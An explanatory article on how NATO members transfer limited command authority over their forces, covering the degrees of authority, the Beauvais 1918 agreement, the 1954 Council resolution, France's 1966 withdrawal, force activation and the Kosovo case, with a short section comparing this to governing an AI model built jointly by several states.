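# NATO transfer of authority, and whether it could govern a jointly built AI

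## Why NATO members share command without giving it up

Transfer of authority is the formal act by which a member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) places a military force under an Allied commander. The member hands over limited authority, sets conditions on its use and can take it back. It keeps full command, the complete military authority over a force, including its administration and discipline. According to NATO's top-level doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), full command exists only within a nation's own services, so no NATO commander holds it over the forces that members send.

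NATO members share command because someone has to be able to move units from several armies at short notice, and a committee of governments is too slow for that. But each government answers at home for the lives of its soldiers, so none will let a foreign officer or government decide alone whether they fight. Even NATO's mutual defence pledge leaves that decision with the members. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which can include armed force but does not have to.

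### The Council, the Military Committee and SACEUR

The North Atlantic Council (NAC) is NATO's highest political body, and every member has a seat on it. It decides by consensus, so the other members cannot outvote a government that objects. The Military Committee, which ranks below the Council, advises it on military policy and guides the Alliance's two strategic commanders. The members' chiefs of defence sit on the Committee, and their military representatives stand in for them from day to day.

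One of those two is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands all NATO operations and is responsible to the Military Committee for their conduct. General Dwight D. Eisenhower became the first SACEUR on 2 April 1951, and General Alexus Grynkewich of the United States Air Force has held the post since 4 July 2025, according to NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* (2025). The holder is traditionally an American officer who also commands US forces in Europe.

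SACEUR works from Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), near Mons in Belgium. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* (2024) describes the commands under SHAPE. Three joint force commands, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia, can each run a major operation. Separate land, maritime and air commands support them from Izmir, Northwood and Ramstein.

Nearly all the troops, ships and aircraft that these headquarters direct belong to the members. When the Council authorises an operation, SACEUR, who has overall command of every NATO operation, works out which forces the mission needs and then has to request most of them from the governments.

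### Two chains of command

A force that a member contributes, such as a British battalion in a NATO land operation, answers to two chains of command at once.

The Allied chain of command runs from the Council through the Military Committee to SACEUR, then through a joint force command and a land headquarters to the battalion. Orders about the mission, which cover where to go, what to hold and whom to support, come down this chain.

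British forces also have a national chain of command, which runs to London. The Chief of the Defence Staff delegates operational command, a degree of authority below full command, to a joint commander, normally the Chief of Joint Operations at Northwood. In a coalition, the joint commander normally appoints a British national contingent commander. The United Kingdom also keeps points of contact inside the NATO headquarters running the operation, so that the joint commander and the Ministry of Defence retain oversight of what British troops are doing.

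Each nation keeps full control of discipline and administration for its own forces. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists other areas where an Allied commander's influence over a transferred force may be restricted: maintenance, supply, movement into and within the theatre, and some medical care. A nation may also restrict how its forces are used, and the receiving commander needs to know these restrictions, called caveats, before planning.

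NATO uses "transfer" for moving authority from a national chain of command into its own, and "delegation" for a commander passing authority to a subordinate within one chain. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so any authority an Allied headquarters has over the battalion comes from what London originally transferred.

The arrangement weakens unity of command, the first principle of multinational command in NATO's 2022 doctrine. Under that principle, a single commander has the authority to direct all forces towards the agreed objective. The same passage allows that command relationships will have to acknowledge the constraints nations place on their contributions. For forces outside the commander's authority, the fallback is unity of effort, which depends on coordination. The commander can then ask and persuade, and may have to refer a dispute upward, which takes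 time.

### Beauvais, April 1918

The governments fighting Germany in the First World War reached a similar bargain in spring 1918. For most of the war, the British and French armies on the Western Front had no common commander. To address this, the Allies tried in February 1918 to create a shared reserve of about thirty divisions, roughly a seventh of the British, French and Italian total, under a committee chaired by the French general Ferdinand Foch. The national commanders were reluctant to give up the divisions, and the reserve still did not exist when the Germans attacked on 21 March.

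Five days into the offensive, British and French leaders met at Doullens and charged Foch with coordinating their armies. British prime minister David Lloyd George explained in a statement of 30 March, reproduced as *Lloyd George on Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander*, that the enemy had enjoyed the incalculable advantage of "fighting as one army".

On 3 April, at Beauvais, the Allies put fuller terms on paper and brought in the United States. The text, which Charles Horne printed in his *Source Records of the Great War* (1923) and which is available as *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander*, is two paragraphs long. Georges Clemenceau and Lloyd George signed it as heads of government, alongside six generals, among them Foch himself, Philippe Pétain, Douglas Haig and the American commander John J. Pershing. It divides authority in this way:

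- Foch coordinates the Allied armies on the Western Front, with all the powers he needs to do so effectively, and has the strategic direction of military operations.
- The British, French and American commanders-in-chief exercise "to the fullest extent" the tactical direction of their own armies.
- Each commander-in-chief may appeal to his government if, in his opinion, Foch's instructions place his army in danger.

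The right of appeal favors the national commander. He needs only to believe that his army is in danger and does not have to prove it. He appeals to his own government, which is not a neutral judge between him and Foch, the supreme commander. The text also has no rule on whether Foch's instruction stands during the appeal, which matters in a battle.

At a meeting of Allied leaders on 1 and 2 May, Lloyd George called the clause "a very important reservation", according to the American diplomatic liaison officer Frazier's report to Washington (*File No. 763.72Su/86*). The leaders were discussing whether to extend Foch's authority to Italy. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, complained that the Beauvais agreement could be interpreted in two ways. He finally accepted it for Italian troops fighting in France, but for the front in Italy he accepted only the looser coordination agreed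 at Doullens. He said he would accept Foch as supreme commander there too once French, British and American armies were fighting beside the Italians under the same conditions. Italy thus gave Foch different amounts of authority over its troops depending on where they were fighting and which allies were fighting beside them.

Under the Beauvais terms, Pershing could favour central direction and still want to keep the armies separate. In the same discussion, he said he was convinced of the need for a supreme commander and thought it might be useful to extend the principle to Italy. In another exchange with Foch, recorded in the State Department's *File No. 763.72Su/52*, he insisted that the United States had entered the war as an independent power and must look forward to fighting as an independent army.

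Foch received his powers before his title. He became commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France on 14 April, according to the reference entry *Abbeville Conference*. Four days later, the British ambassador in Washington, Reading, informed the US government that France had agreed to the designation (Reading, 1918, *File No. 763.72/9617*).

Governments reached the Beauvais agreement within two weeks of the German attack, after failing to make a much smaller scheme work in the quiet weeks before. The agreement is good evidence of what governments will sign under threat of defeat, but weaker evidence of what they will accept in peacetime, over years, for forces that may never fight.

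### The 1954 resolution

NATO had to settle that peacetime question, and its 1954 answer owed a great deal to Germany. The Western powers wanted West German troops to help defend Europe, while West Germany's neighbours wanted assurance about who would control them. A treaty to create a single European army failed in the French National Assembly in August 1954. Nine governments then met in London from 28 September to 3 October. The State Department's *Conference documents* include a working party's report that dealt with a German defence contribution and SACEUR's forces on the Continent together.

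The Council took up the results in Paris on 22 October. In NATO's *Resolution adopted by the North Atlantic Council on the Results* (1954), it treated them as parts of a general settlement that also covered the end of the occupation of West Germany. The provisions on command are in NATO's *Resolution adopted by the North Atlantic Council to implement Section IV* (1954), named after the fourth section of the London Conference's Final Act.

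The Council decided that all member forces stationed in the area of Allied Command Europe would come under SACEUR or another appropriate NATO command. It made exceptions for forces intended to defend overseas territories and for others that NATO recognised as suitable to remain under national command. A government that wanted to keep forces under national command had to report them to the Council and explain why in broad terms. Later changes would go through NATO's Annual Review, the yearly joint examination of each member's defence effort.

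The Council gave SACEUR and the governments a check on each other over the movement of forces. SACEUR decided where combat forces would be located, but only after consulting the national authorities concerned and getting their agreement. The governments agreed not to redeploy those forces or use them operationally within the area without SACEUR's consent, subject to any political guidance from the Council. The governments' promise restricted what a state could do with its own army on the European mainland, and restricting the German army was a large part of its purpose.

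The Council also let SACEUR call for reports on the level and effectiveness of the forces under him, their equipment and their supplies, and carry out field inspections. He had direct control over the higher training of the national forces assigned to him in peacetime. Western European Union, the defence pact that West Germany was about to join, was setting ceilings on its members' forces on the mainland. A high-ranking officer on SACEUR's side would regularly send its council some of this information so that it could check whether members were keeping to the ceilings. Countries that had been at war with each other nine years earlier could therefore rely on an Allied commander's inspections as well as on one another's word.

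The area covered by the resolution excluded North Africa, and the status of British and American forces in the Mediterranean did not change.

NATO's 2025 doctrine still traces its commanders' authority to this resolution and to a policy, issued in the Military Committee document MC 57/3, *Overall Organization of the Integrated NATO Force*, that defines the commanders' functions and the designation of forces. But it describes the transfer of forces differently. In 1954, a force stationed in the area went to SACEUR unless its government reported an exception that NATO recognised. In the 2025 account, nations transfer authority in response to a Council Execution Directive or under a specific arrangement, and each nation sets its own conditions, such as function, time and location. The resolution appears to matter now mainly as the source of the commanders' authority, and it is a poor guide to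 how much of that authority they can expect in a given operation.

### France leaves the integrated command

The arrangement's most serious test came in March 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that France, a founding member, would withdraw from the integrated commands, stop placing forces at NATO's disposal and no longer accept Allied units or headquarters on its soil unless France controlled them. The 1954 resolution contains no procedure for leaving. Changes to which forces stayed under national command were supposed to go before the Council in the Annual Review, but de Gaulle announced a decision he had already made.

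France's allies had no practical way to stop de Gaulle from withdrawing French forces from NATO command. The troops had remained under French full command throughout, so they obeyed when Paris recalled them. France stayed a party to the North Atlantic Treaty and kept its seat on the Council, and it returned to the integrated command structure in 2009. The episode shows that a member could leave the command arrangements without leaving the Alliance. It also shows that the governments' 1954 promise to seek SACEUR's consent before redeploying their forces held only as long as a government wished to remain inside the system.

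France also had leverage because it hosted SHAPE, which had been at Rocquencourt, outside Paris, since 1951. SHAPE moved to Mons in 1967, according to NATO's history of the command. A headquarters can move in about a year, at some cost and with considerable disruption. The other members lost the site but kept the staff, the plans and their own armies.

### The same problem with a jointly built AI

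Several states that built an advanced AI model together would face a problem similar to the one the Allied governments faced with Foch. They would want the model to act promptly on somebody's instructions, and each state would want assurance that the others could not use it for purposes that state had never accepted. As of October 2026, no such joint AI, meaning one that several states pay for, train and govern together, is publicly known to exist. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models. European states pay jointly for supercomputers, but sharing machines is a much smaller commitment than sharing control of a model. Governments could therefore still design the rules for sharing control before they have a joint model to fight over.

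A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Running the model takes computing power, in practice large numbers of specialised chips in a data centre. Each running copy is called an instance, and many instances can run at once from the same weights, doing different jobs for different users. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it, which means adjusting the numbers further so that it behaves differently. Developers also write rules for the model's behaviour, such as which requests it should refuse and whose instructions take priority, and train the model to follow them. This training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

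Some of this maps onto the military case. Giving an instance a job resembles giving a battalion a mission, and states could limit the authority to do so by function, time or place. The host state, where the weights and computers are located, would be in a position like France's in 1966, except that it might keep the model as well as the building. Full command is the hardest part to map. A British battalion belongs to Britain before, during and after its service with NATO, and its soldiers know which government can call them home. A model that five states trained together has no prior national owner. Its instances have no nationality, and a government that wanted to withdraw its share would have no separate contingent to recall.

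## Choosing how much authority to hand over

A government that places a force under an Allied commander has to state how much authority goes with it. NATO's 2022 doctrine defines seven degrees of authority for the whole Alliance, so that a Polish general who receives a Dutch brigade knows which orders he can give it without first asking the Dutch government. Nations normally transfer only two of the seven, operational command and operational control. Commanders mostly use the lower degrees when they delegate part of that authority to subordinates.

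### From full command to tactical control

Full command is the authority to issue orders on every aspect of military operations and administration, and no nation transfers it. The word "command" implies less authority in an international setting than it does inside a national army.

Operational command (OPCOM) is the most authority a nation transfers. Its holder can assign missions or tasks to subordinate commanders, deploy units, reassign forces, and keep or delegate the lower degrees of authority. OPCOM does not include responsibility for administration. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2024), SACEUR traditionally receives OPCOM for an operation. Apart from full command, only OPCOM lets a commander task-organise a force, which means regrouping its units to suit a mission. For example, a commander might take a tank company from one brigade and attach it to an infantry battalion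 in another.

Under operational control (OPCON), a commander directs assigned forces in specific missions or tasks, usually limited by function, time or location. The commander can deploy the units and can keep or delegate tactical command or control of them. OPCON does not cover using parts of a unit separately, or administration and supply. The edition of NATO's *AJP-3* that the 2025 doctrine on the conduct of operations replaced gives the example of forces that a commander may use for only one phase of an operation. The commander can still give such a force its own mission, provided it relates to the commander's overall mission.

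The holder of tactical command (TACOM) can assign tasks, but only for a mission that a higher authority has already set. According to the same older edition, commanders use TACOM to lend out a unit they want back intact for a later role. For example, a corps might lend a division its bridging engineers for one river crossing. The loan ends when the engineers finish the task or the agreed time runs out, and until then the division cannot use them in a role the corps did not intend.

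Tactical control (TACON) is the detailed and usually local direction of the movements a unit must make to carry out its task. It typically applies when a unit is inside another formation's area. TACON lets the commander responsible for that area decide which ground the visiting unit occupies and how it fits into the local defence.

### Supply, administration and consultation

Administrative control (ADCON) covers personnel management, supply, services and other matters outside the operational mission. No NATO commander has it over the forces that nations assign.

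Logistics control (LOGCON) is a partial exception to the rule that supply stays national. A nation can give a NATO commander some authority over its logistics units in the area of operations, and it specifies how much in its transfer of authority letter. The commander can then set priorities among those units and coordinate their work, but the nation still owns the supplies. The commander could therefore send one country's fuel convoy down a crowded road ahead of another's, but could not give the fuel to a third country's tanks unless the letter allowed it. NATO had not yet settled the wording of the LOGCON definition when the 2022 doctrine came out.

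Some officers have to coordinate forces they cannot give orders to. For this, NATO's 2025 doctrine describes "coordinating authority", which lets its holder require the organisations involved to consult one another but not compel them to agree. If they cannot agree, the holder refers the matter to the appropriate higher authority. A weaker permission, "direct liaison authorised", only allows two organisations to contact each other without going through their superiors.

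Coordinating authority matters most in peacetime. *NATO Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Young, 2002) found that commanders of multinational formations earmarked for NATO generally had only this authority until a crisis came. They could ask a foreign brigade to train for a particular task but could not require it to. The exception was the German-Netherlands corps, whose two governments had given its commander a special "integrated directing and control authority". He could give instructions to all military and civilian personnel under him and set priorities for both national contingents, but the two states kept their sovereign rights in the narrowest sense.

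### What each degree permits

The 2025 doctrine distinguishes the degrees by five activities: organising the force for tasks, assigning missions, delegating authority, coordinating movement and protection, and planning. A chart in the British printing of the older edition of NATO's *AJP-3* matches the degrees to the same five activities and two more, assigning tasks and administration.

| Activity | Full command | OPCOM | OPCON | TACOM | TACON |
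|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organise the force for tasks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assign missions | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | No |
| Assign tasks within the force's existing purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | No |
| Delegate authority | OPCOM and below | OPCOM and below | OPCON and below | TACOM and below | TACON only |
| Coordinate movement, local defence and force protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
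| Plan and coordinate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take responsibility for administration and logistics | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A mission is the purpose a commander gives a force, such as holding a town, and a task is a job that serves that purpose, such as blocking the road from the east. A commander with OPCON can set new missions within the limits set when the force was transferred, while a commander with TACOM can only set tasks.

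The chart's row on delegation does not quite match the definitions. Under the definition of OPCON, its holder can delegate tactical command and tactical control. Under the chart and the commentary in the 2022 doctrine, the holder can also delegate OPCON itself. A nation that wants OPCON to stay with a particular headquarters would be wise to write that into its terms.

### Operational command against operational control

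A government's main choice is between OPCOM and OPCON. In the 2025 doctrine, they differ in where the commander can use the force and whether it has to stay together.

OPCOM lets the commander, usually SACEUR, use a force anywhere in its assigned area of operations, while OPCON limits him to the strategic plan that the North Atlantic Council has approved. Suppose a nation sends a brigade under a plan to defend the Baltic states, and the fighting spreads to the Black Sea. If the brigade's area of operations includes both regions, SACEUR could send it south under OPCOM. Under OPCON, he would need a Council-approved plan that covered the move. Since the Council decides by consensus, the government that sent the brigade would have a second chance to refuse.

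Under OPCON, the commander must also keep the force's structure intact unless the nation has agreed otherwise. One practical reason the doctrine gives is sustainment. The units in a brigade usually share workshops, medical teams and fuel supplies, and a battalion that leaves may have to leave these behind. Another reason is that several nations may have built a contribution together. If one country provides the infantry and another provides the artillery that protects it, removing the artillery exposes the first country's soldiers. Such partnerships often rest on affiliation, a standing link between units.

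These reasons are sound, but they do not account for all the limits that nations set. A shortage of fuel trucks does not explain why a government would let its soldiers join one phase of an operation and not the next. The older edition was more open about the political motive, stating that a nation may have an interest in constraining how others use its force.

### A brigade of three battalions

Suppose a brigade of three battalions, all from one country, holds a sector in the south of an operation. The NATO commander is considering giving the brigade a new mission, moving it to a northern sector, detaching one battalion to help a neighbour, and punishing a soldier who fell asleep on guard.

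| Authority over the brigade | New mission | Move to another sector | Detach a battalion | Discipline a soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command (national only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPCOM | Yes | Yes, within the area of operations | Yes | No |
| OPCON | Yes, within the plan and the nation's limits | Yes, within the plan and the nation's limits | No, unless the nation agrees | No |
| TACOM | No, only tasks within the current mission | Only if the current mission requires it | No | No |
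| TACON | No | No, only local movements | No | No |

The other kinds of authority would not help the commander with any of the four. LOGCON covers only the brigade's supply units. With coordinating authority, the commander could make the brigade's leaders discuss a move but could not order one. ADCON stays with the nation.

The choice between OPCOM and OPCON matters most when the NATO commander wants to detach a battalion from the brigade. Suppose a neighbouring brigade from another country starts to lose ground. With OPCOM, the NATO commander can order a battalion to join the neighbour at once and fight under its orders. With OPCON, the commander cannot split the brigade but can order all of it to support the neighbour, if the plan and the nation's conditions allow that. The brigade's own commander might then send one battalion across and keep command of it. The troops would be in the right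 place, but the two brigade commanders would have to cooperate on the same ground, and neither could give the other orders.

The alternative is to ask the nation for permission. Young relates an account that General M.J. Wilmink, who commanded NATO's land forces in central Europe, gave to fellow army leaders in 1994. Wilmink had directed one national contingent to reallocate assets to another country's force. The contingent's commander had to seek approval from his national authorities, and Wilmink nearly lost the battle because of the wait. This happened in a period of multinational exercises, so nobody died because of the delay. But an exercise is also a fairly easy test, because the government being asked has no casualties to fear and little reason to hesitate.

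TACOM would give the commander even less authority. If a higher headquarters had sent the brigade to hold the southern sector, the commander could tell it which bridges to guard and which roads to block. But only the higher headquarters could send it north to counter-attack, because that would be a new mission. TACON would suit a simpler case, where the brigade was only passing through and the local commander had to find it a route and a place to stop.

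A NATO commander cannot discipline the sleeping guard under any degree of authority, because discipline remains a national responsibility. The NATO commander can complain to the brigade commander, who deals with the soldier under national rules.

### The same words in Washington and Paris

The United States and NATO agree on the highest level of authority. *JP 3-16*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for multinational operations, states that the President cannot relinquish national command over US forces. It notes that NATO and the European Union call this authority full command.

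Below that level the two systems differ. Young counted three American levels of authority: combatant command for the most senior commanders, operational control for the component commanders under them, and tactical control for service commanders. The American list has no operational command, but US operational control appears to cover some of what NATO puts under that heading. It normally includes authority to organise subordinate forces as well as to employ them, while NATO's operational control excludes authority to organise them.

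An American general in a NATO post could easily misread OPCON, because the American and NATO definitions differ. Given OPCON of an Allied brigade, the general might order one of its battalions to join another formation, which the American definition allows. The brigade commander, following the NATO definition, would refuse because he believes his country never transferred that authority. The general would think the commander was disobeying a lawful order. They might not discover that they were using different definitions until the battalion failed to move.

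The opposite misunderstanding is also possible. American officers who bring a brigade to NATO under OPCON might expect the Allied commander to regroup it when necessary, but a commander who follows NATO's definition would keep it whole and perhaps waste some of its strength. This mistake is less dangerous because nobody exceeds their authority, and a conversation would clear it up.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution in their doctrine that partner nations may not share the American vocabulary for command relationships, and they call for implementing agreements that specify which authorities a commander has over which forces. SACEUR has particular reason to take care because he also commands US forces in Europe and must use both NATO's vocabulary and the American one.

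French usage caused a different confusion. Young reported that the French used their term for operational command to mean, in essence, full or national command. A French minister asked for operational command could therefore think the request was for full command, which no government gives away. Young wrote before France rejoined the integrated command structure, and French usage may have changed since.

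Nations also altered the terms by attaching caveats when they wanted to give a little more or less authority than a standard degree. Labels such as "OPCON+" and "OPCOM–" came into use, but the plus sign shows only that a commander has some extra authority, without specifying what it is.

### How much to give

One argument for handing over more authority rests on the principle, in NATO's 2022 doctrine, that a subordinate's authority should match the task. A general who has to hold a front line but cannot regroup his brigades has too little authority for his task. After the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, General Klaus Naumann, who chaired the Military Committee, argued that a NATO commander should have the greatest possible unity of command. He wanted nations to think through "to which degree they are really willing to transfer authority to NATO".

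Land forces need larger transfers of authority than naval or air forces. Young explains that the design of a ship or an aircraft largely settles what it can do. A frigate built to hunt submarines can join an Allied task group as a complete weapon system, so the Allied commander needs only a few powers to use it. The commander of an army formation, by contrast, combines infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers afresh for each mission and may have to recombine them when the situation changes. OPCON does not include the power to do this.

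Smaller contingents have made the problem worse. During the Cold War, NATO combined armies almost entirely at the level of the corps, a formation of several divisions. Each national corps had a commander with full command, so he could regroup its battalions overnight without asking anyone abroad. Once nations began to contribute divisions and brigades to multinational corps, the same regrouping could move battalions from one nation's contingent to another's and need a government's permission.

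A working group set up by the army chiefs of NATO's central region tried to match the degree of authority to the mission. For a multinational corps, it recommended OPCOM in collective defence and in peace enforcement, where the commander might have to fight and would have to protect the force. It recommended OPCON for conflict prevention, peacemaking, peacekeeping, humanitarian aid and peace building.

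That division makes sense because delay is the greater risk in one group and losing control is the greater risk in the other. In collective defence, allies may lose a town while their commander waits an hour for a government's answer. In a peacekeeping mission, a day's wait usually does little harm, and a government has more to fear from its peacekeepers becoming combatants in a fight its parliament never approved.

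There are good reasons to hand over less authority even when combat is likely. If a small country sends its only deployable brigade, detaching one battalion removes a third of its deployable force, and the foreign commander who takes it does not answer to that country's voters. OPCON keeps the brigade together under officers the government appointed, and the government decides again if the plan changes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an American President also considers the size of the force when choosing a command relationship, along with the mission, the risks, the expected duration and the rules on using force.

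Some nations may hand over less authority than NATO doctrine expects. Under that doctrine, a commander normally has at least OPCON over all NATO forces in the area of operations. But the British additions to the older edition describe a national contingent commander who keeps at least OPCON and is likely to pass only TACOM to the multinational force. The British text covers multinational forces in general, which may account for part of the difference, since Britain has less reason to trust a hastily assembled coalition than a standing alliance. Even so, a NATO commander might not get OPCON over a British brigade.

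Young was more critical of such reservations. He thought nations found vague degrees of authority useful because they could appear to take part in a multinational force without giving its commander the authority to carry out the mission. He reported that NATO had made little progress in adopting the working group's recommendations. The 2022 doctrine still says only that nations normally transfer OPCOM, OPCON or both.

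Young proposed treating command authority like rules of engagement, the instructions that state when a force may use its weapons. For each operation, governments would list what the commander may and may not do, such as detaching a battalion or changing a mission. The brigade commander in the earlier example could then check the list, whatever "operational control" meant in Washington. A list would also be easier to turn into instructions for an AI. But governments would have to negotiate for longer before each operation, when the commander most wants the troops to arrive. Young accepted that NATO would have to test the idea in seminars, simulations and exercises before relying on it. NATO has kept its standard degrees of authority, and its 2022 definition of operational control is close to the one Young printed twenty years earlier.

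## Activating forces, transferring authority and appointing commanders

After a government chooses the degree of authority to transfer, its force stays under national command until the Council, SACEUR and the government itself have taken several more decisions. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the Military Committee's MC 0133 policy series governs how the Alliance starts, approves, executes and cancels its plans. The 2011 edition of NATO's doctrine on the conduct of operations sets out the steps for activating forces under those plans, and the 2025 edition outlines the same steps more briefly.

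### From the Council's directive to the national offers

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Force activation directive | The Council tells SACEUR to start assembling a force | Any member, by withholding consensus |
| Activation warning | SACEUR tells governments what force he needs and when | Any member, if the warning needs Council approval |
| Statement of requirements | SACEUR lists the units and capabilities for the mission | No single government, but the list binds none of them |
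| Force offers | Governments offer units and discuss them at a conference | Each government, for its own units |
| Activation request | SACEUR formally asks for the offered units and governments confirm them | Each government, for its own units |
| Execution directive and activation order | The Council approves the plan and orders its execution, and SACEUR activates the force | Any member, by withholding consensus |
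| Transfer of authority | Each government gives SACEUR a stated degree of authority | Each government, for its own units |

A member can stop an operation for everyone by withholding consensus in the Council, but at the national steps it can withhold only its own units. A government that dislikes an operation but wants to avoid a quarrel can therefore let the Council agree and then offer nothing. Germany did roughly this in 2011, when it let NATO take command of the air campaign over Libya but sent no combat forces.

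The 2011 doctrine recommends that the Council issue the force activation directive when it approves the concept of operations, a short account of how the commander intends to carry out the mission. SACEUR can then look for troops while his staff write the full operation plan. This saves time, but governments have to start offering units before they have seen that plan. SACEUR may also sound out governments informally before the directive to learn which are likely to refuse.

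Governments can try to influence the plan before SACEUR issues the activation warning, which outlines the mission and gives the key dates. In Britain, a commitments staff in the Ministry of Defence does this, according to the British additions to *AJP-3.13*, NATO's doctrine on moving forces to and from an operation. The staff supports the Council's early discussions so that allies know what Britain intends to contribute before NATO confirms its plans for finding forces.

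SACEUR's staff prepare the statement of requirements by deciding what troops each task in the plan needs. Governments reply with informal offers, and SACEUR calls a force generation conference, where governments discuss the offers and how to move the units. He then summarizes the offers and proposes a force. If nobody has offered something the plan needs, such as a field hospital, he can ask again or change the plan, but he cannot order a member to send it. Under NATO's 2025 doctrine, the search for missing forces continues during the operation, so an operation can begin without everything its commander asked for.

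NATO's procedure has also included an activation request, in which NATO formally requests named units that governments had offered informally. Governments answer with a force preparation message confirming what they will send. A government can still withdraw a unit after that, but by then other members have planned around it, and withdrawing it is politically harder.

Countries outside NATO go through a similar process with extra checks. The Council has to approve their participation, and if NATO has not already certified their forces, an Allied command or a NATO member examines them first. The examiners look at equipment, medical facilities, political restrictions and whether the unit can communicate with others in English. Under the 2011 doctrine, these countries also sign letters of agreement on participation, finance and security, because they have not agreed to NATO's procedures.

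### The activation order and the transfer message

Once the Council has approved the operation plan and issued an execution directive, SACEUR sends an activation order. The order starts the release of national forces and the transfer of authority to SACEUR, and it authorises NATO's own headquarters and units to deploy.

Some units have to arrive before the main force, such as the engineers who prepare a port or the signallers who set up a headquarters. The Council can authorise these "enabling forces" to deploy early, and a separate activation message then starts the transfer of authority over them. Without that authorisation, a government may still send them ahead, but they remain under national command. The 2011 doctrine also allows the Council to authorise the whole force to deploy before the execution directive in urgent cases.

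Under the 2025 doctrine, assigned reinforcements may need national approval in addition to the Council's before they deploy, and in some countries this means a vote in parliament. Planners have to allow time for this in the deployment timetable.

In the transfer itself, a government states which force it is handing over, from what date, to what degree and on what conditions. Suppose Denmark sends a battalion to Latvia. The terms might be:

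- **Force:** one mechanised battalion of 800 soldiers.
- **Degree:** operational control, to SACEUR.
- **Start:** 06:00 on 1 May, at the port of Aarhus.
- **Purpose:** defence of the Baltic states under the plan that the Council has approved.
- **Area:** Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.
- **End:** 31 October.

Under these terms, SACEUR could move the battalion from Latvia to Estonia in July without asking the Danish government, if the plan allowed it. He could not send it to Poland or keep it into November.

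Denmark would need to specify how much authority it was transferring. Under NATO's deployment doctrine, a transfer gives SACEUR operational command unless a specific agreement restricts it. If a government wanted to give only operational control but forgot to write that down, SACEUR could expect to break up its battalion and regroup the companies.

The date and place of transfer determine who controls the forces' journey, but NATO's guidance on them is inconsistent. In one paragraph of the 2025 doctrine, nations transfer authority when their forces arrive in the area of operations. In another, they do so earlier, at a NATO assembly area or at the point of embarkation, where the force boards its ships or aircraft. The deployment doctrine favours the port of embarkation for high-readiness forces because the commander can then control the order in which they arrive.

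Without that control, infantry from one country might land two days before the air defence battery that another country had promised for their protection. A government may still prefer a later transfer, because an early one gives an Allied commander a say over soldiers who have not yet left home. It must also finish training the force before the transfer, and an early date leaves less time.

### Kosovo, 1998 to 1999

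NATO took the Council steps publicly during the Kosovo crisis, when it threatened the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia with air strikes over its treatment of the province's Albanians. On 24 September 1998, the Council approved an activation warning for a limited air operation and a longer, phased air campaign. The warning let commanders identify the aircraft and other assets they would need, but NATO (1998) stressed that any use of force would require further Council decisions.

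The Council agreed to the activation orders on 13 October, nineteen days later. Secretary General Javier Solana said at a press conference (NATO, 1998) that the limited air operation would not begin for at least 96 hours. When a reporter asked why diplomats had earlier spoken of 48 hours, Solana replied that the military needed that long, but the Council wanted to give negotiations more time. He would not say what would happen after the 96 hours.

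The activation orders made the threat of strikes credible, but the strikes did not follow. Two weeks later, Solana (1998), in *Statement to the Press by NATO Secretary General Dr. Javier Solana*, described the orders as a way to back up diplomacy. He, SACEUR and General Naumann had been to Belgrade to press President Slobodan Milošević to comply with United Nations resolutions.

On 30 January 1999, the Council took the unusual step of letting Solana decide whether to authorise strikes on Yugoslav territory. NATO (1999) announced that he would also take into account the conduct of the Kosovo Albanian side. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Empowered to Order Airstrikes in Yugoslavia* (1999) reported that he could act without the slow process of seeking approval from sixteen capitals.

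In practice, Solana kept consulting the Allies. According to NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Situation in Kosovo* (1999), he was still completing those consultations on 22 March. That day, the Council also let him decide on a broader range of air operations, subject to further consultation. The bombing began on 24 March, more than five months after the activation orders.

In October, a government that opposed the strikes could have blocked them by refusing consensus. After the decision of 30 January, it had to persuade Solana not to use his authority, or persuade every other member to agree to withdraw it. It could still withhold its own aircraft. The consultations show that Solana did not want to use his authority against a member's open opposition, but the announcement did not require him to obtain unanimous agreement.

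### Delegation after the transfer

Once a government has transferred authority to SACEUR, every later step is delegation within NATO's own chain of command.

Under NATO's deployment doctrine, SACEUR usually delegates operational control to the commander of a joint task force, the multinational force that NATO assembles for the operation. While units travel from the port towards the area where they will serve, the officer who runs their reception and onward movement should have tactical control over them. In the Danish case, that officer could tell the battalion to take a particular road at midnight but could not give it a mission. Once the battalion arrived, the task force commander could delegate authority over it to the land commander, who might give a brigade commander tactical command.

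Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so if Denmark limited the use of its forces to the Baltic states, that limit would bind every officer in the chain of command.

The commander who delegates authority can always change the terms. Suppose the task force commander has given the brigade tactical command of the Danish battalion until Friday, to guard a bridge. If the enemy attacks elsewhere on Wednesday, the task force commander can end the arrangement and use the battalion there. SACEUR could likewise take operational control from one task force commander and give it to another. NATO's 2025 doctrine calls this "regaining" authority. Confusingly, it uses "retaining" for the ordinary case, when the higher commander takes authority back after the subordinate has finished the mission.

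SACEUR cannot change Denmark's conditions, though, because Denmark attached them to the transfer. If the land commander needs the Danes in Poland, he has to send a request up the Allied chain of command, and someone then has to ask the Danish government.

The rule protects a contributing government only if the conditions reach the officer giving the orders. A duty officer in a brigade headquarters may not know about a restriction that SACEUR's staff understand. The 2025 doctrine addresses part of this problem by making an operations centre at SHAPE responsible for ensuring that the receiving commander gets the right degree of authority. Commanders who delegate must also state their restrictions clearly, and they remain responsible for the result after handing over day-to-day decisions.

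### Authority that SACEUR holds in advance

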